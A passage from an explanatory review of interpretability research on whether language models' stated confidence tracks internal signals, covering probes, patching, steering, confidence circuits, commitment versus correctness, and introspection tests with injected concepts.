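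Kumaran and colleagues also compared how well different measures predicted the stated confidence. They summarised the log-probabilities of the answer tokens by their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and by the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these six measures explained 10 percent of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the post-answer position explained another 38 percent, though the exact amount depends on how the probe is fitted. In a separate analysis with a different setting, the post-answer activations alone explained about 75 percent of the variance, and the activations at the colon before the answer explained about 20 percent.

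These results agree with Kim and Kang's finding that stated confidence is not token confidence put into words. They are weaker evidence for what Kumaran and colleagues call a richer evaluation of the answer, because a familiar topic or an easy type of question could also explain the variance in stated confidence that token probabilities do not. The additional information did not make stated confidence more accurate than the mean token probability, which separated right from wrong answers slightly better (AUROC 0.75, against 0.71 for stated confidence).

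### Is the number a reconstruction?

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects "automatic, sophisticated self-evaluation—not post-hoc reconstruction". Whether this is right depends on whether they mean that the evaluation happens before the model is asked for its confidence or that it is part of producing the answer.

Changing the activations at the post-answer position changes the rating, which is good evidence that Gemma does some evaluation before it reaches the request for one. But the opening of the prompt may have led it to do so. Both the long and the short version begin with a statement that Gemma will see a question together with "an answer you previously provided before". A question about the answer would probably follow such an opening, and Gemma may have started to judge the answer for that reason.

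The follow-up used a simpler prompt that contained only the question and then the answer, under the label "Your answer". Activations at the line break still predicted how strongly Gemma would favour "yes" over "no" when later asked to verify the answer (correlation 0.91), so the original opening is not essential. However, a finished answer under that label still looks like something to be graded, so the result does not show that Gemma would evaluate an answer in an ordinary conversation.

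The evidence about what happens while Gemma produces an answer is much weaker, because Gemma was reading its answers rather than writing them. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, since pasting in an answer recreates the activations from when the model wrote it. But that is true only if all the earlier text is also the same. Here it was not, because Gemma had written its answers in response to a prompt that began with the instructions for rating confidence. Neither the run in which Gemma wrote its answers nor the one in which it read them shows what happens when a model answers a question with no indication that it will be asked about its confidence.

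Gemma's ratings also differed between the two runs. They had a correlation of only 0.63, although the question and answer were the same in both. If Gemma had stored a fixed confidence when it first gave the answer and later reported it, the ratings should have agreed more closely. The surrounding prompt evidently influences the rating considerably.

The number is therefore at least partly grounded in an evaluation that Gemma made on reaching the end of the answer. But it may well be a reconstruction of how sure Gemma was while choosing the answer. The null result at the colon before the answer and the graded ratings of answers that Gemma never wrote both suggest this. A second-order evaluator would also behave this way. Whether the evaluation tracks correctness is a separate question, and *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that reported confidence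 tracks correctness less than it tracks commitment.

### Other models, and a model that reasons first

The main pattern held when Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma for a number from 0 to 100, and when they gave it mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions from MMLU. It also held in the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, though steering had weaker effects. Qwen rarely used the ends of the scale, so the researchers had to contrast answers it rated "Likely" with those it rated "Unlikely". They did not test whether small changes in prompt wording, or an instruction to sound confident, would alter the results.

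They also tested Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, and included this reasoning in the confidence prompt. After they corrupted the question, the reasoning and the answer, restoring the activations at the post-answer position recovered a substantial part of the confidence, while restoring those at the control token had no effect. Swapping activations between questions also changed the stated confidence, mainly when a low-confidence question received activations from a high-confidence one.

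Averaging out the post-answer position, however, had no more effect than averaging out the control token. This may be because Magistral can take its confidence directly from the reasoning. A probe showed that information about the coming rating built up during the reasoning, and by the last reasoning token it was about as easy to read as at the post-answer position. For a model like this, if changing the activations after the answer didn't change the stated confidence, that would not show that the confidence was made up.

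### A circuit for high confidence

Zhao and colleagues worked backwards from the number to the parts of the model that produce it, using the cases they had selected from their answer swaps in small Qwen and Llama models. Their score from those swaps, the target-set logit difference or TSLD, covers six high numbers and six low ones at the reporting token:

TSLD = (1/6) Σ_{c in H} logit(c) − (1/6) Σ_{c in L} logit(c)

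H = {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} and L = {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

Each number is represented by its first token. Taking the difference has an advantage over looking at high numbers alone, because an intervention that damages the output might lower every logit, which would leave the TSLD unchanged. When the answer changed, the change in TSLD correlated with the change in stated confidence (0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama).

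They then looked for the connections that carry this preference. A model's components include attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Two components are connected if the output of one feeds into the input of the other. Both models have more than 500,000 such connections, too many to test one by one, so Zhao and colleagues estimated the importance of each:

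score(a → b) = (output of a with the wrong answer − output of a with the true answer) × (average gradient of TSLD at the input of b)

The gradient measures how much the TSLD would change if b's input changed slightly. At a single point, it can be close to zero even for an important component, because the component's effect may have levelled off there. Zhao and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over five points between the two prompts.

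Removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 0.6 percent of the total, eliminated 74 to 79 percent of the TSLD in the four combinations of model and dataset tested. In Qwen, on questions about less well-known people and things, the TSLD started at 10.05 and fell by 7.92, roughly as much as when the true answer replaced the wrong one. The most important components were mainly MLPs in the middle and later layers. Eight of Qwen's ten highest-ranked components on this dataset were also in the top ten on both other datasets. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, two datasets shared nine of the top ten.

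### A default habit of confidence?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that this circuit may give the model a default bias towards high confidence. They argue that if stated confidence reflected how well the model knew a fact, the circuit should resemble the one that retrieves the fact and should vary with the task. But the two circuits shared only about three of their top ten components, and the confidence circuit barely varied between datasets.

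However, a model that genuinely reports its confidence might look much the same. Any model that writes its confidence as a number will need some of the same components each time, whatever the number is based on. Similarly, a car's speedometer uses the same needle on every road and is separate from the engine, but it still shows the car's speed. The circuit also depended somewhat on the wording of the request. With three other wordings, six to eight of the top ten components stayed the same.

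The scoring method is also poorly suited to finding a default. It starts from the difference between a component's output with the wrong answer and its output with the true one, so a component that pushed equally hard towards 90 whatever the answer would score zero. **The method finds a circuit that responds to the answer**, even if the circuit does not respond to whether the answer is true.

Zhao and colleagues got more useful evidence by altering the circuit on all the questions, not just the selected ones. Replacing the activations of the ten main components with averages cut Llama's calibration error on the questions about less well-known topics from 0.570 to 0.018. However, stating the same low confidence for every answer could reduce the error as much. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right and 0 for wrong), also penalises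 a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. This score was worse after the replacement (0.161) than after moderate steering (0.146), even though steering left a higher calibration error (0.063). The replacement therefore seems to have removed useful differences in confidence between answers along with the overconfidence. If so, the same components affect both the general level of confidence and how it varies from one answer to another.

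Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) tested for a default more directly in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*. They gave Qwen3-4B short stories in which, for example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out two boxes, the model can be certain where the pencil is. If it rules out only one, the model should say that the pencil "might" be in a particular box. Using a tool that breaks activations into features, they found some features that were more active when the story settled the answer and others that were more active when it didn't.

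Suppressing the 20 main uncertainty features stopped the model from expressing uncertainty, even where it had done so correctly. Suppressing the 20 main certainty features had no effect, and the model remained certain every time. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model is certain by default and that a small set of features overrides this. On this account, a model can be overconfident because its internal signal of doubt is too weak, even if it has no internal signal of high confidence.

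The override worked much better for words than for numbers. Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident statements, but only 1 of 241 overconfident scores when the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, because the model was already giving "5" a probability of 0.95 on average. The model also had to give a number without first stating an answer, so a 5 could have meant that it was sure the story left the matter open.

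A strong default might also explain the lopsided swap results in Magistral, which rated about 92 percent of its answers "Almost certain". Activations from a high-confidence question would only have to restore that usual rating, while those from a low-confidence question would have to overcome it. A model with a strong default could have a real internal signal of doubt and still output 90 nearly every time.

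## Does the internal signal track being right or being ready to commit?

A model's stated confidence can closely track an internal signal and still misdescribe what that signal represents. For example, "I am 90 percent sure it's Canberra" is a claim about the chance that Canberra is right, but the 90 might instead reflect how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

Dharshan Kumaran tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (June 2026), with a design borrowed from experiments on rats. In those experiments, a rat smells a mixture of two odours, goes left or right depending on which is stronger, and then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. Researchers use its willingness to wait as the measure of its confidence.

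In Kumaran's version, a model first answers a question. A separate prompt then shows it the question with its answer and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. Neither prompt mentions abstaining. In the second phase, the model sees the question and its answer again and chooses whether to commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain, which replaces it with "I don't know". Unlike the rats, the model gives its confidence and its decision separately, so we can ask which of two things the confidence predicts better:

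decision-truth gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for the decision measures how well confidence separates the answers the model committed to from those it withheld. A positive gap (this AUROC minus the AUROC for correctness) means stated confidence is a better predictor of whether the model commits to an answer than of whether the answer is right.

Kumaran tested four models that answer directly and four that reason first, with Qwen 3 235B tested in both modes. The gap for stated confidence averaged +0.16 over 46 conditions, which varied the model, question set, rating scale and wording of the decision prompt. For token confidence (here, the calibrated probability of the chosen option), the average gap over 23 conditions was indistinguishable from zero. The table shows the results for four-option factual questions when models rated their confidence in ten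 verbal classes.

| Model | Stated confidence, AUROC for correctness | Stated confidence, AUROC for decision | Gap | Gap for token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | +0.26 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | +0.10 | −0.06 |

The results for token confidence varied a lot around the average. In GPT-4o, the gap for token confidence was nearly as large as the gap for stated confidence. The contrast between the two measures is clearest in Gemma 4, whose stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones but did quite well at separating the answers it would keep from those it would withhold.

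### Noise, or a second ingredient?

A positive gap does not by itself show that stated confidence contains more than an estimate of correctness. Someone who trusts a poor weather forecast takes an umbrella whenever it predicts rain, so the forecast predicts whether they take an umbrella better than whether it rains, even though it is only a forecast of rain. In the same way, a model that acts on a poor estimate of correctness will show a gap.

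Kumaran therefore compares two accounts. On both, the model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. They differ in what the confidence is made of:

Noisy evidence: stated confidence = evidence of being right + noise

Added commitment: stated confidence = evidence of being right + readiness to commit

To separate the two accounts, Kumaran used token confidence as a stand-in for the evidence and removed from stated confidence whatever a straight-line fit on token confidence could predict. Kumaran argues that under the noisy-evidence account, the remainder should be only noise and predict neither correctness nor the decision. Under the added-commitment account, it should predict the decision but not correctness. The results roughly matched the added-commitment account. In the models that answer directly, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for the decision and 0.49 for correctness.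 When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from token confidence, the remainder predicted both, with medians of 0.63 and 0.69.

However, **the test does not separate the two accounts as Kumaran states them.** If the model abstains when its noisy confidence falls below a threshold, the noise also affects the decision, so the noise alone should predict abstention. For example, suppose the evidence and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, and the model withholds the least confident half of its answers. The noise then has an AUROC of 0.83 for the decision and 0.5 for correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran attributes to a commitment signal.

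The analysis rules out noise that affects only the rating. The rating and the later decision must share some factor that token confidence lacks and that only weakly predicts correctness. But that factor could be an error in the model's estimate of whether it is correct, and the model may then act on that estimate. In that case, "I am 90 percent sure" would accurately report a mistaken estimate.

As further evidence that the remainder does not indicate correctness, Kumaran reports that its AUROC for correctness was below 0.5 in four of the eight combinations of model and question set, so a higher remainder went with more wrong answers. This may be largely an artefact of ratings that hardly vary. On difficult questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, 98.6 percent of Gemma 4's valid numerical ratings were 100. Subtracting a part that rises with token confidence from a number that is nearly always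 100 leaves a remainder that falls as token confidence rises. The remainder's AUROC for correctness in that case was 0.215, close to the 0.20 that would result from reversing token confidence, which itself scored 0.80. The same arithmetic would lower the scores of verbal ratings that cluster at the top of the scale.

A separate analysis avoids this problem and supports the main point. When Kumaran used all the confidence measures together to predict correctness, token confidence alone accounted for 42 to 87 percent of what they could explain, while each verbal measure typically added about 2 percent. So in these models, stated confidence adds little information about correctness beyond what token confidence already provides.

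Changing the stakes would better distinguish readiness from belief. If a wrong answer has worse consequences, a model should be less ready to commit, but the chance that Canberra is the capital stays the same. Kumaran compared a cautious decision prompt ("It's better to be safe than sorry") with a neutral one, and the gap appeared with both. But the models gave their ratings before seeing either prompt, so the comparison can't show whether a warning would have lowered them.

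### Is token confidence a fair comparison?

The analysis assumes that token confidence captures most of the evidence behind an answer. This is plausible when a model picks one of four options without reasoning, because the probabilities of the options determine its choice. It is much less plausible for the models that reason first, because their reasoning has usually determined the answer before they write it.

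Kumaran usually cut off these models' written reasoning after 95 percent of its length, asked for an answer and recorded the probabilities. In four of the seven cases where this measure was available, it predicted correctness less well than stated confidence did. Controlling for such a weak measure leaves much of the evidence in place. Stated confidence kept a median of 87 percent of its power to predict abstention after Kumaran controlled for both token confidence and whether the answer was right. But recording only whether an answer was right does not capture how good the model's grounds for it were.

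In some of these models, stated confidence also tracked correctness fairly well. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, it had an AUROC of 0.77 for correctness on MMLU-Pro and 0.96 for the decision. Stated confidence can therefore be useful for judging whether an answer is right even when there is a large gap between the two AUROCs.

Another objection is that some of the gap may come from the format of the prompts. For both the rating and the decision, the model sees a question with "Your previous answer" and must give a judgement. For token confidence, it sees only the question and the options. If a model tends to trust answers displayed in the first way, or to distrust certain kinds, that tendency will affect the rating and the decision but not token confidence.

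An earlier experiment partly answers this objection. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) offered abstention as a fifth option alongside the four possible answers, so the model decided without seeing an earlier answer. In all four models they tested, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after they controlled for token confidence, although token confidence predicted correctness better. So the shared format can't explain the whole link between stated confidence and the decision, though it may explain why the link was so strong in the later study.

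### Predicting the decision from the activations

Kumaran then looked for the two quantities inside Gemma 4 at the post-answer position, where swaps and patches had already shown that Gemma 3 keeps a signal that drives its stated confidence. The recording ended there, before any mention of abstaining. One linear probe learned to predict whether the answer was correct, and another whether the model would later commit to it. The correctness probe reached an AUROC of 0.66, and the decision probe 0.94. For Gemma 3, the scores were 0.64 and 0.95.

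The activations also predicted the decision better than all the confidence measures combined. The combined measures reached about 0.82 in Gemma 4 and only 0.65 in Gemma 3. The model's ratings therefore express only part of the information at the post-answer position.

The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is weaker evidence than it seems. The decision is the model's own output and, without sampling randomness, depends entirely on the text and the model, while correctness depends on the world. If a model has never learned who won an obscure award, its activations can't show whether its guess is right, though they may well show what it will do with the guess. It would be fairer to compare the decision with the model's own later judgment of whether the answer is correct.

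In the study of error correction by Kumaran and colleagues, a probe at the post-answer position predicted Gemma 3's later yes-or-no verdict on its answers to open trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.99, or 0.96 among wrong answers alone. **The same position therefore predicts what the model will judge to be true at least as well as what it will commit to.** This means "what the model takes to be true" describes the signal as well as "readiness to commit" does.

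Kumaran makes a stronger claim about Gemma 4, that something close to a yes-or-no decision already exists before the model is told that it may abstain. Along the direction found by the decision probe, answers fell into two clusters, and the smaller one contained 15.7 percent of them, close to the 15.3 percent that the model later withheld. But when the later prompt left out its cautionary sentences, Gemma 4 withheld only 3.3 percent of its answers. The recorded activations come before either prompt and are the same in both cases, so they can't contain a finished decision if the later wording changes the outcome for most of the withheld answers. A graded signal with a threshold that depends on the prompt fits both results.

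It is also unclear when the signal arises. As a control, Kumaran recorded activations at the end of the question, where the probes reached only 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, and concluded that the signal emerges largely after the model has committed to an answer. But the model reads the list of options between the end of the question and its answer. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma 3 at the colon after the options, just before it answered. Activations there explained 39 percent of the variance in stated confidence and 58 percent of the variance in token confidence. Activations at the end of the question explained almost none. Reading the options was evidently enough to produce part of the signal. This may not conflict with the trivia experiments, in which interventions at the colon before the answer had no effect on stated confidence. In multiple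 choice, a model can compare the possible answers before it writes one, and its later rating may not use the information that a probe can read at the colon.

### Steering the decision

To test whether these signals cause the model's decision as well as predict it, Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along two directions. One was derived from answers the model had rated high and low in confidence, and the other from answers with high and low token confidence. Kumaran removed the part the two directions shared. Pushing the model towards low stated confidence then made it abstain more often. Pushing it towards high stated confidence reduced abstention only slightly, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. Steering with the part specific to token confidence also changed the decision.

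This shows that a direction connected with stated confidence, and distinct from token confidence, can influence whether the model commits, but not that the signal stored after the answer normally does so. Kumaran took the direction from the post-answer position but added it at the last token of the decision prompt, where the model is about to write A for commit or B for abstain. Adding it there could make one letter more likely without changing any evaluation of the answer, which is the problem of causal bypassing again.

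The result also comes only from Gemma 4, because the two directions were too similar to separate in Gemma 3. In Gemma 4, their cosine similarity (0 means a right angle) was between 0.35 and 0.48 in the layers Kumaran steered. In Gemma 3 it reached about 0.80, so removing the shared part leaves little of either direction. The post-answer signal has been studied most closely in Gemma 3, so the best evidence for that signal and the best evidence for a separate commitment component come from different models.

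### How far apart are accuracy and stated confidence?

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* reports a much sharper separation. Miao and Ungar asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to solve problems, to rate their confidence that they could solve them, or to do both. They used 50 attempts at each problem to estimate how likely a model was to solve it, and trained one probe to predict this accuracy and another to predict stated confidence. Both probes worked reasonably well in Qwen2.5-7B, explaining up to 55 percent of the variance in accuracy and up to 85 percent of the variance in stated confidence. Yet the cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

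Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but fails to use it when it states its confidence as a number, which they call a readout failure.

A cosine near zero is weak evidence for this, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Cosines between random directions in d dimensions have a standard deviation of about 1/√d. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 activations at each layer and position, which gives 0.017, so two unrelated directions would produce roughly a value below 0.04. Two closely related probes might also produce such a value. Suppose two activations carry the same signal and each probe reads a different one. The probes' weights are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of zero, although their predictions are identical.

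Miao and Ungar recognise that comparing single directions may miss shared information, and their appendix contains a better test. They found ten directions that together captured the information about accuracy their probes could detect, and removed all ten from the activations. The confidence probe kept 96 to 99 percent of its explanatory power. When they removed the ten confidence directions instead, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96 percent. Each probe lost essentially all its explanatory power when its own ten directions were removed, so leftover copies of the removed information can't explain why the other probe still worked.

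A model's stated confidence and its actual success rate therefore seem to be largely separate in the activations, at least where a linear probe can read them. This is partly the same finding as the poor match between the two already seen in the model's behavior. If stated confidence has little to do with how often the model succeeds, accurate probes for the two will necessarily make different predictions.

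The comparison also addresses a different question from the answer-swap and patching experiments. Miao and Ungar ask the model to "rate your confidence that you can solve it correctly", without solving it. The model is therefore predicting whether it can solve a problem rather than evaluating an answer, and there is no answer for it to be ready to commit to. It could predict this well by recognising hard types of problem, without any access to its own processing.

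### When a model solves and rates together

Miao and Ungar report that the relation between accuracy and confidence reverses when the model both solves a problem and rates its confidence. They compared differences in average activations rather than probe weights. The confidence direction is the average for high ratings minus the average for low ratings, and the accuracy direction is the same difference between problems with high and low accuracy. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it did both tasks. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem makes the model more confident.

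Miao and Ungar's prompts don't fit this explanation. The combined prompt tells the model to rate its confidence before solving the problem, so the reasoning can't have contaminated the rating. They also state that they used activations from the last token of the prompt throughout, before the model had written anything. The instruction to solve the problem might still change how the model represents it.

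The reversal may instead come from which problems ended up in each group. The averages pick up anything that differs between the groups, such as the length or topic of the problems. If a model gives higher ratings to long problems in one condition and to short ones in the other, the cosine can change sign even if the model's estimate of its own ability stays the same. These cosines are far larger than chance would produce between random directions, but much of the variation in activations lies along a few directions, so two averages can easily line up or oppose each other for reasons unrelated to confidence.

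This also affects how to read the cosines of 0.35 to 0.80 in the Gemma models, which come from averages too. They compare stated confidence with token confidence, whereas Miao and Ungar compare stated confidence with actual success. Kumaran's probes for correctness and for the decision had a cosine of −0.01 in Gemma 4 and about −0.03 in Gemma 3, close to zero like the probe weights of Miao and Ungar. A cosine therefore means little unless we know which method produced it. In Gemma 3, one method gives nearly perpendicular directions and another gives nearly parallel ones, for related but not identical pairs of quantities.

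### Setting the number from outside

Miao and Ungar could still control the stated confidence very well by steering. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45 percent without steering, 18 percent with strong downward steering and 86 percent with equally strong upward steering. A direction from mathematics problems also worked on trivia, and directions from models without chat training partly worked on the chat versions.

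To obtain the direction, they asked each question under eleven sets of instructions, most of which told the model how sure to be. One set told the model that it was "extremely uncertain" about its mathematical abilities and should give ratings below 20 for most problems. They then subtracted the activations for low ratings from those for high ratings on the same question. This keeps the difficulty of the question fixed, but the high and low ratings then differ largely because of the instructions. The direction may therefore represent how confident the model has been told to sound.

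They used it to correct the model's confidence, steering the stated number towards a probe's estimate of the model's chance of solving each problem. The expected calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. The number became more accurate because an outside system chose it. Printing the probe's estimate would presumably have served the user equally well, and the result doesn't show whether the model can use the same information when it reports its confidence unaided.

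### Does the model use the signal?

A model's confidence is harder to dismiss as a learned phrase if it changes what the model does as well as what it says. The abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues provides evidence that it does. When GPT-4o could abstain, it declined 57 percent of the questions and answered 69 percent of the rest correctly, compared with 64 percent when it had to answer every question. Its token confidence, measured before abstention was an option, predicted which questions it would decline. The effect was about ten times as large as that of a question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant documents. GPT-4o behaved as if it needed to be about 77 percent sure before it answered.

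The researchers also told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. As they raised the threshold, GPT-4o abstained more often, and its earlier confidence still affected its decisions about as much as the threshold did. But it didn't follow the rule exactly. At 80 percent confidence and a 46 percent threshold, it should always have answered, but the statistical model fitted to its behaviour predicts that it would abstain half the time.

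For a causal test, they steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. The model abstained on 28.2 percent of questions without steering, 66.5 percent with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0 percent with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The effect is large, but they built the steering direction by contrasting questions on which the model's best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions on which the two probabilities were close. The direction therefore partly represents the tendency to abstain, not just confidence, so adding or subtracting it should change how often the model abstains.

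Their analysis of how the steering worked has a similar problem. It attributes 67 percent of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers. But confidence in abstaining is the probability of writing "5", the number of that option, and the model abstains when "5" is the most probable number. The shift is therefore almost the same thing as the decision it is meant to explain. Kumaran's later steering of Gemma 4 avoids this problem because its direction came from ratings the model gave before it knew about abstention, though the effect was mostly one-way.

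### Which mistakes can it fix?

A signal that represented only readiness to commit would predict whether a model will keep its answer, but not whether the model could replace it with a better one. In the error-correction study, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 answer trivia questions, state its confidence, judge whether its answer was correct, and then answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 percent, even though the model had judged 68 percent of its wrong answers correct.

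Among wrong answers, stated confidence helped predict which ones the model would later judge to be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.74. Token confidence did no better than chance, at 0.48. This agrees with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts a model's later behaviour, though the behaviour here is judging whether an answer is true.

Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which of the new answers were right, and all the outward measures together scored 0.48. A probe at the post-answer position scored 0.61. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the outward measures scored 0.57 and the probe scored 0.77. The probe reached 0.86 when Gemma had to classify the relation between two sentences, but that task has only three possible labels, so a model that rejects one has only two left to choose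 from.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the activations show whether the model "has the knowledge to fix" its answer. For Gemma's trivia answers, 0.61 is only modestly better than guessing, and a probe might achieve it by detecting questions on which second attempts tend to succeed. They controlled for this by adding an estimate of how reliably the model knows the answer to each question, and the post-answer activations still improved the predictions. But the improvement was statistically about ten times stronger with this control than without it, which suggests that the control analysis covered a different and larger set of answers. If so, it doesn't rule out this explanation for the 856 relevant answers.

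Here too, Gemma was rereading its answer, so the activations may contain information it had not worked out when choosing. Still, the post-answer position seems to hold some information about the facts as well as a disposition to keep or withhold an answer. Very little of that information reaches the user, since the stated confidence does not show whether the model could fix a mistake.

### Is overconfidence one thing?

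If stated confidence and the decision to commit came from a single signal, a model that was overconfident in one would be about equally overconfident in the other. Mazzaccara and colleagues (August 2026) compared three ways of expressing doubt in Qwen3-4B, using their stories about objects hidden in boxes. When a story left the location open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of cases if it could choose its own words, such as "is" or "might be". That rose to 27 percent if it could reply "I don't know", and to 80 percent if it had to give a number from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as certain, so the model could have avoided the error by answering 4.

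The three forms of expression are not entirely separate. Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected nearly all the errors in wording but almost none of the numbers. It also made the model say "I don't know" in 30 of the 82 cases where it should have but had not. A shared signal of doubt therefore seems to affect the wording strongly, the decision to abstain less, and the number hardly at all. But the prompts also differed, so some of the difference may come from how the model understood the request.

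Kumaran's larger models show a similar split between words and numbers. When a model rated the same answers both in verbal classes and on a scale from 0 to 100, the rank correlation between its two ratings ranged from 0.36 to 0.51 on the factual questions and from 0.03 to 0.46 on MMLU-Pro. The verbal classes predicted abstention better than the numbers in Gemma 4, while the reverse was true in Qwen 3. If both ratings reflect readiness to commit, each also contains a good deal of separate error, and which one reflects it more closely depends on the model.

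## Is the model reporting on itself, or could the same report arise without self-access?

Steering Gemma 3 towards high confidence raised the confidence it stated, but perhaps only by making high numbers more likely. Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. It occurs when an experimenter changes a state and the report changes to match, but the intervention changed the report directly rather than through the state.

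Their examples include fine-tuning as well as steering. Fine-tuning a model to take risks may also teach it the sentence "I am risk-seeking", which it would keep repeating even if it stopped taking risks. Adding the direction for "bread" to a model's activations may make it say it is thinking about bread just because the word has become more likely.

### Noticing an injection and naming it

In his best-known experiment, Lindsey told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their activations. On some trials he added the direction for a concept, and he asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about. When he added the direction for text in capitals, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It did so before writing anything about loudness, so it hadn't inferred the injection from its own text.

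Naming the injected concept is weak evidence of self-access, for the reason the bread example shows, but noticing the injection is stronger evidence. A direction for capital letters is unrelated to the idea of being injected, so Morris and Plunkett saw no plausible way for it to produce "yes, I detect an injection" except through the altered state. They later added a note that even this part of the experiment might not rule out a report that arises without self-access.

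Lindsey has another reason to ask the yes-or-no question of whether a model notices an unexpected thought. If someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about, it can begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" without having recognised anything about itself beforehand. To answer the yes-or-no question, it must also compare its state with the context. Lindsey infers this extra step from the answers and did not find it in the activations.

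Opus 4 and 4.1 both detected and named the injected concept on about 20 percent of trials when the injection was at the best layer and strength. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that Lindsey's production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent, still far below 20 percent. The models failed on most injection trials, and Lindsey warns that they may have invented other details in their reports, such as a thought being "overly intense".

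**Asking a steered model for its confidence is a naming test by this standard.** The experimenter adds a direction for high confidence and then asks for a number that expresses confidence, much like adding a direction for "bread" and asking for a word. This objection applies less to the interventions at Gemma's post-answer position, because the altered activations can affect the number only through later processing. But these interventions don't test whether the model recognises the stored signal as a fact about itself.

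### Does an injection just make "yes" likelier?

Detection is judged by a one-word answer, so anything that makes a model more likely to say "yes" can look like detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measured this bias in Llama 3.1 8B by asking control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. A general shift towards "yes" explained the whole apparent effect on the injection question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reached the same conclusion about a test with apparent detection accuracy as high as 97 percent.

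*Introspection or entropy?*, a critique covering 14 open models, suggests that injections push models towards uncertainty. Injections tended to shrink the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no", so questions that a model would normally answer with a firm "no" moved towards "yes", and many with a firm "yes" moved towards "no". On average, the injection question moved no more than factual questions did, but the difference varied widely between models, from 4.1 logits more in a small Qwen model to 2.8 less in a larger one.

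The critique also shows why a common control is too weak. Lindsey checked that injections did not make models answer "yes" to unrelated questions, but if "yes" starts out extremely unlikely, its logit can rise a lot without changing the answer.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation. They stopped the injection before asking the model about it, so the only trace was in the stored activations. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probabilities rose to 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one.

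The 39.9 percent is the average probability of the word "yes", not the share of injections that Qwen reported in sampled answers. With the document, the injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 80. The control questions with a clear factual answer of "no" can't rule out an equally strong general push toward "yes". The probability of "yes" on those questions rose by less than 0.2 percentage points, but a rise from 0.001 to 0.1 percent would multiply the odds by 100. On questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability changed by up to 26 points, and under several prompts it changed more than on the injection question.

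Other results are harder to explain as a general push. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, and Qwen often picked the injected concept from a list of nine, although it never identified cats or bread.

The role of the document about introspection is also unclear. Accuracy on a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed especially salient, was highest after meaningless filler text, at 84 percent. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 percent. So telling a model that introspection is possible does not reliably bring out the ability.

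Asking a model where a concept was injected, instead of whether one was, rules out a general push towards "yes" as the explanation for a correct answer. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed models ten labelled tokens, added a concept's direction at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the affected token. Gemma 3 12B was right on 66 percent of the injected trials, Qwen3 4B on 54 percent and Llama 3.1 8B on 44 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. With random directions of the same size, the models did worse than guessing.

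These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that had been easiest to locate in earlier trials. Llama also named a token on 37 percent of the trials with no injection. Still, the result is good evidence that even fairly small models can detect where someone has changed their activations.

### Knowing that something changed, but not what

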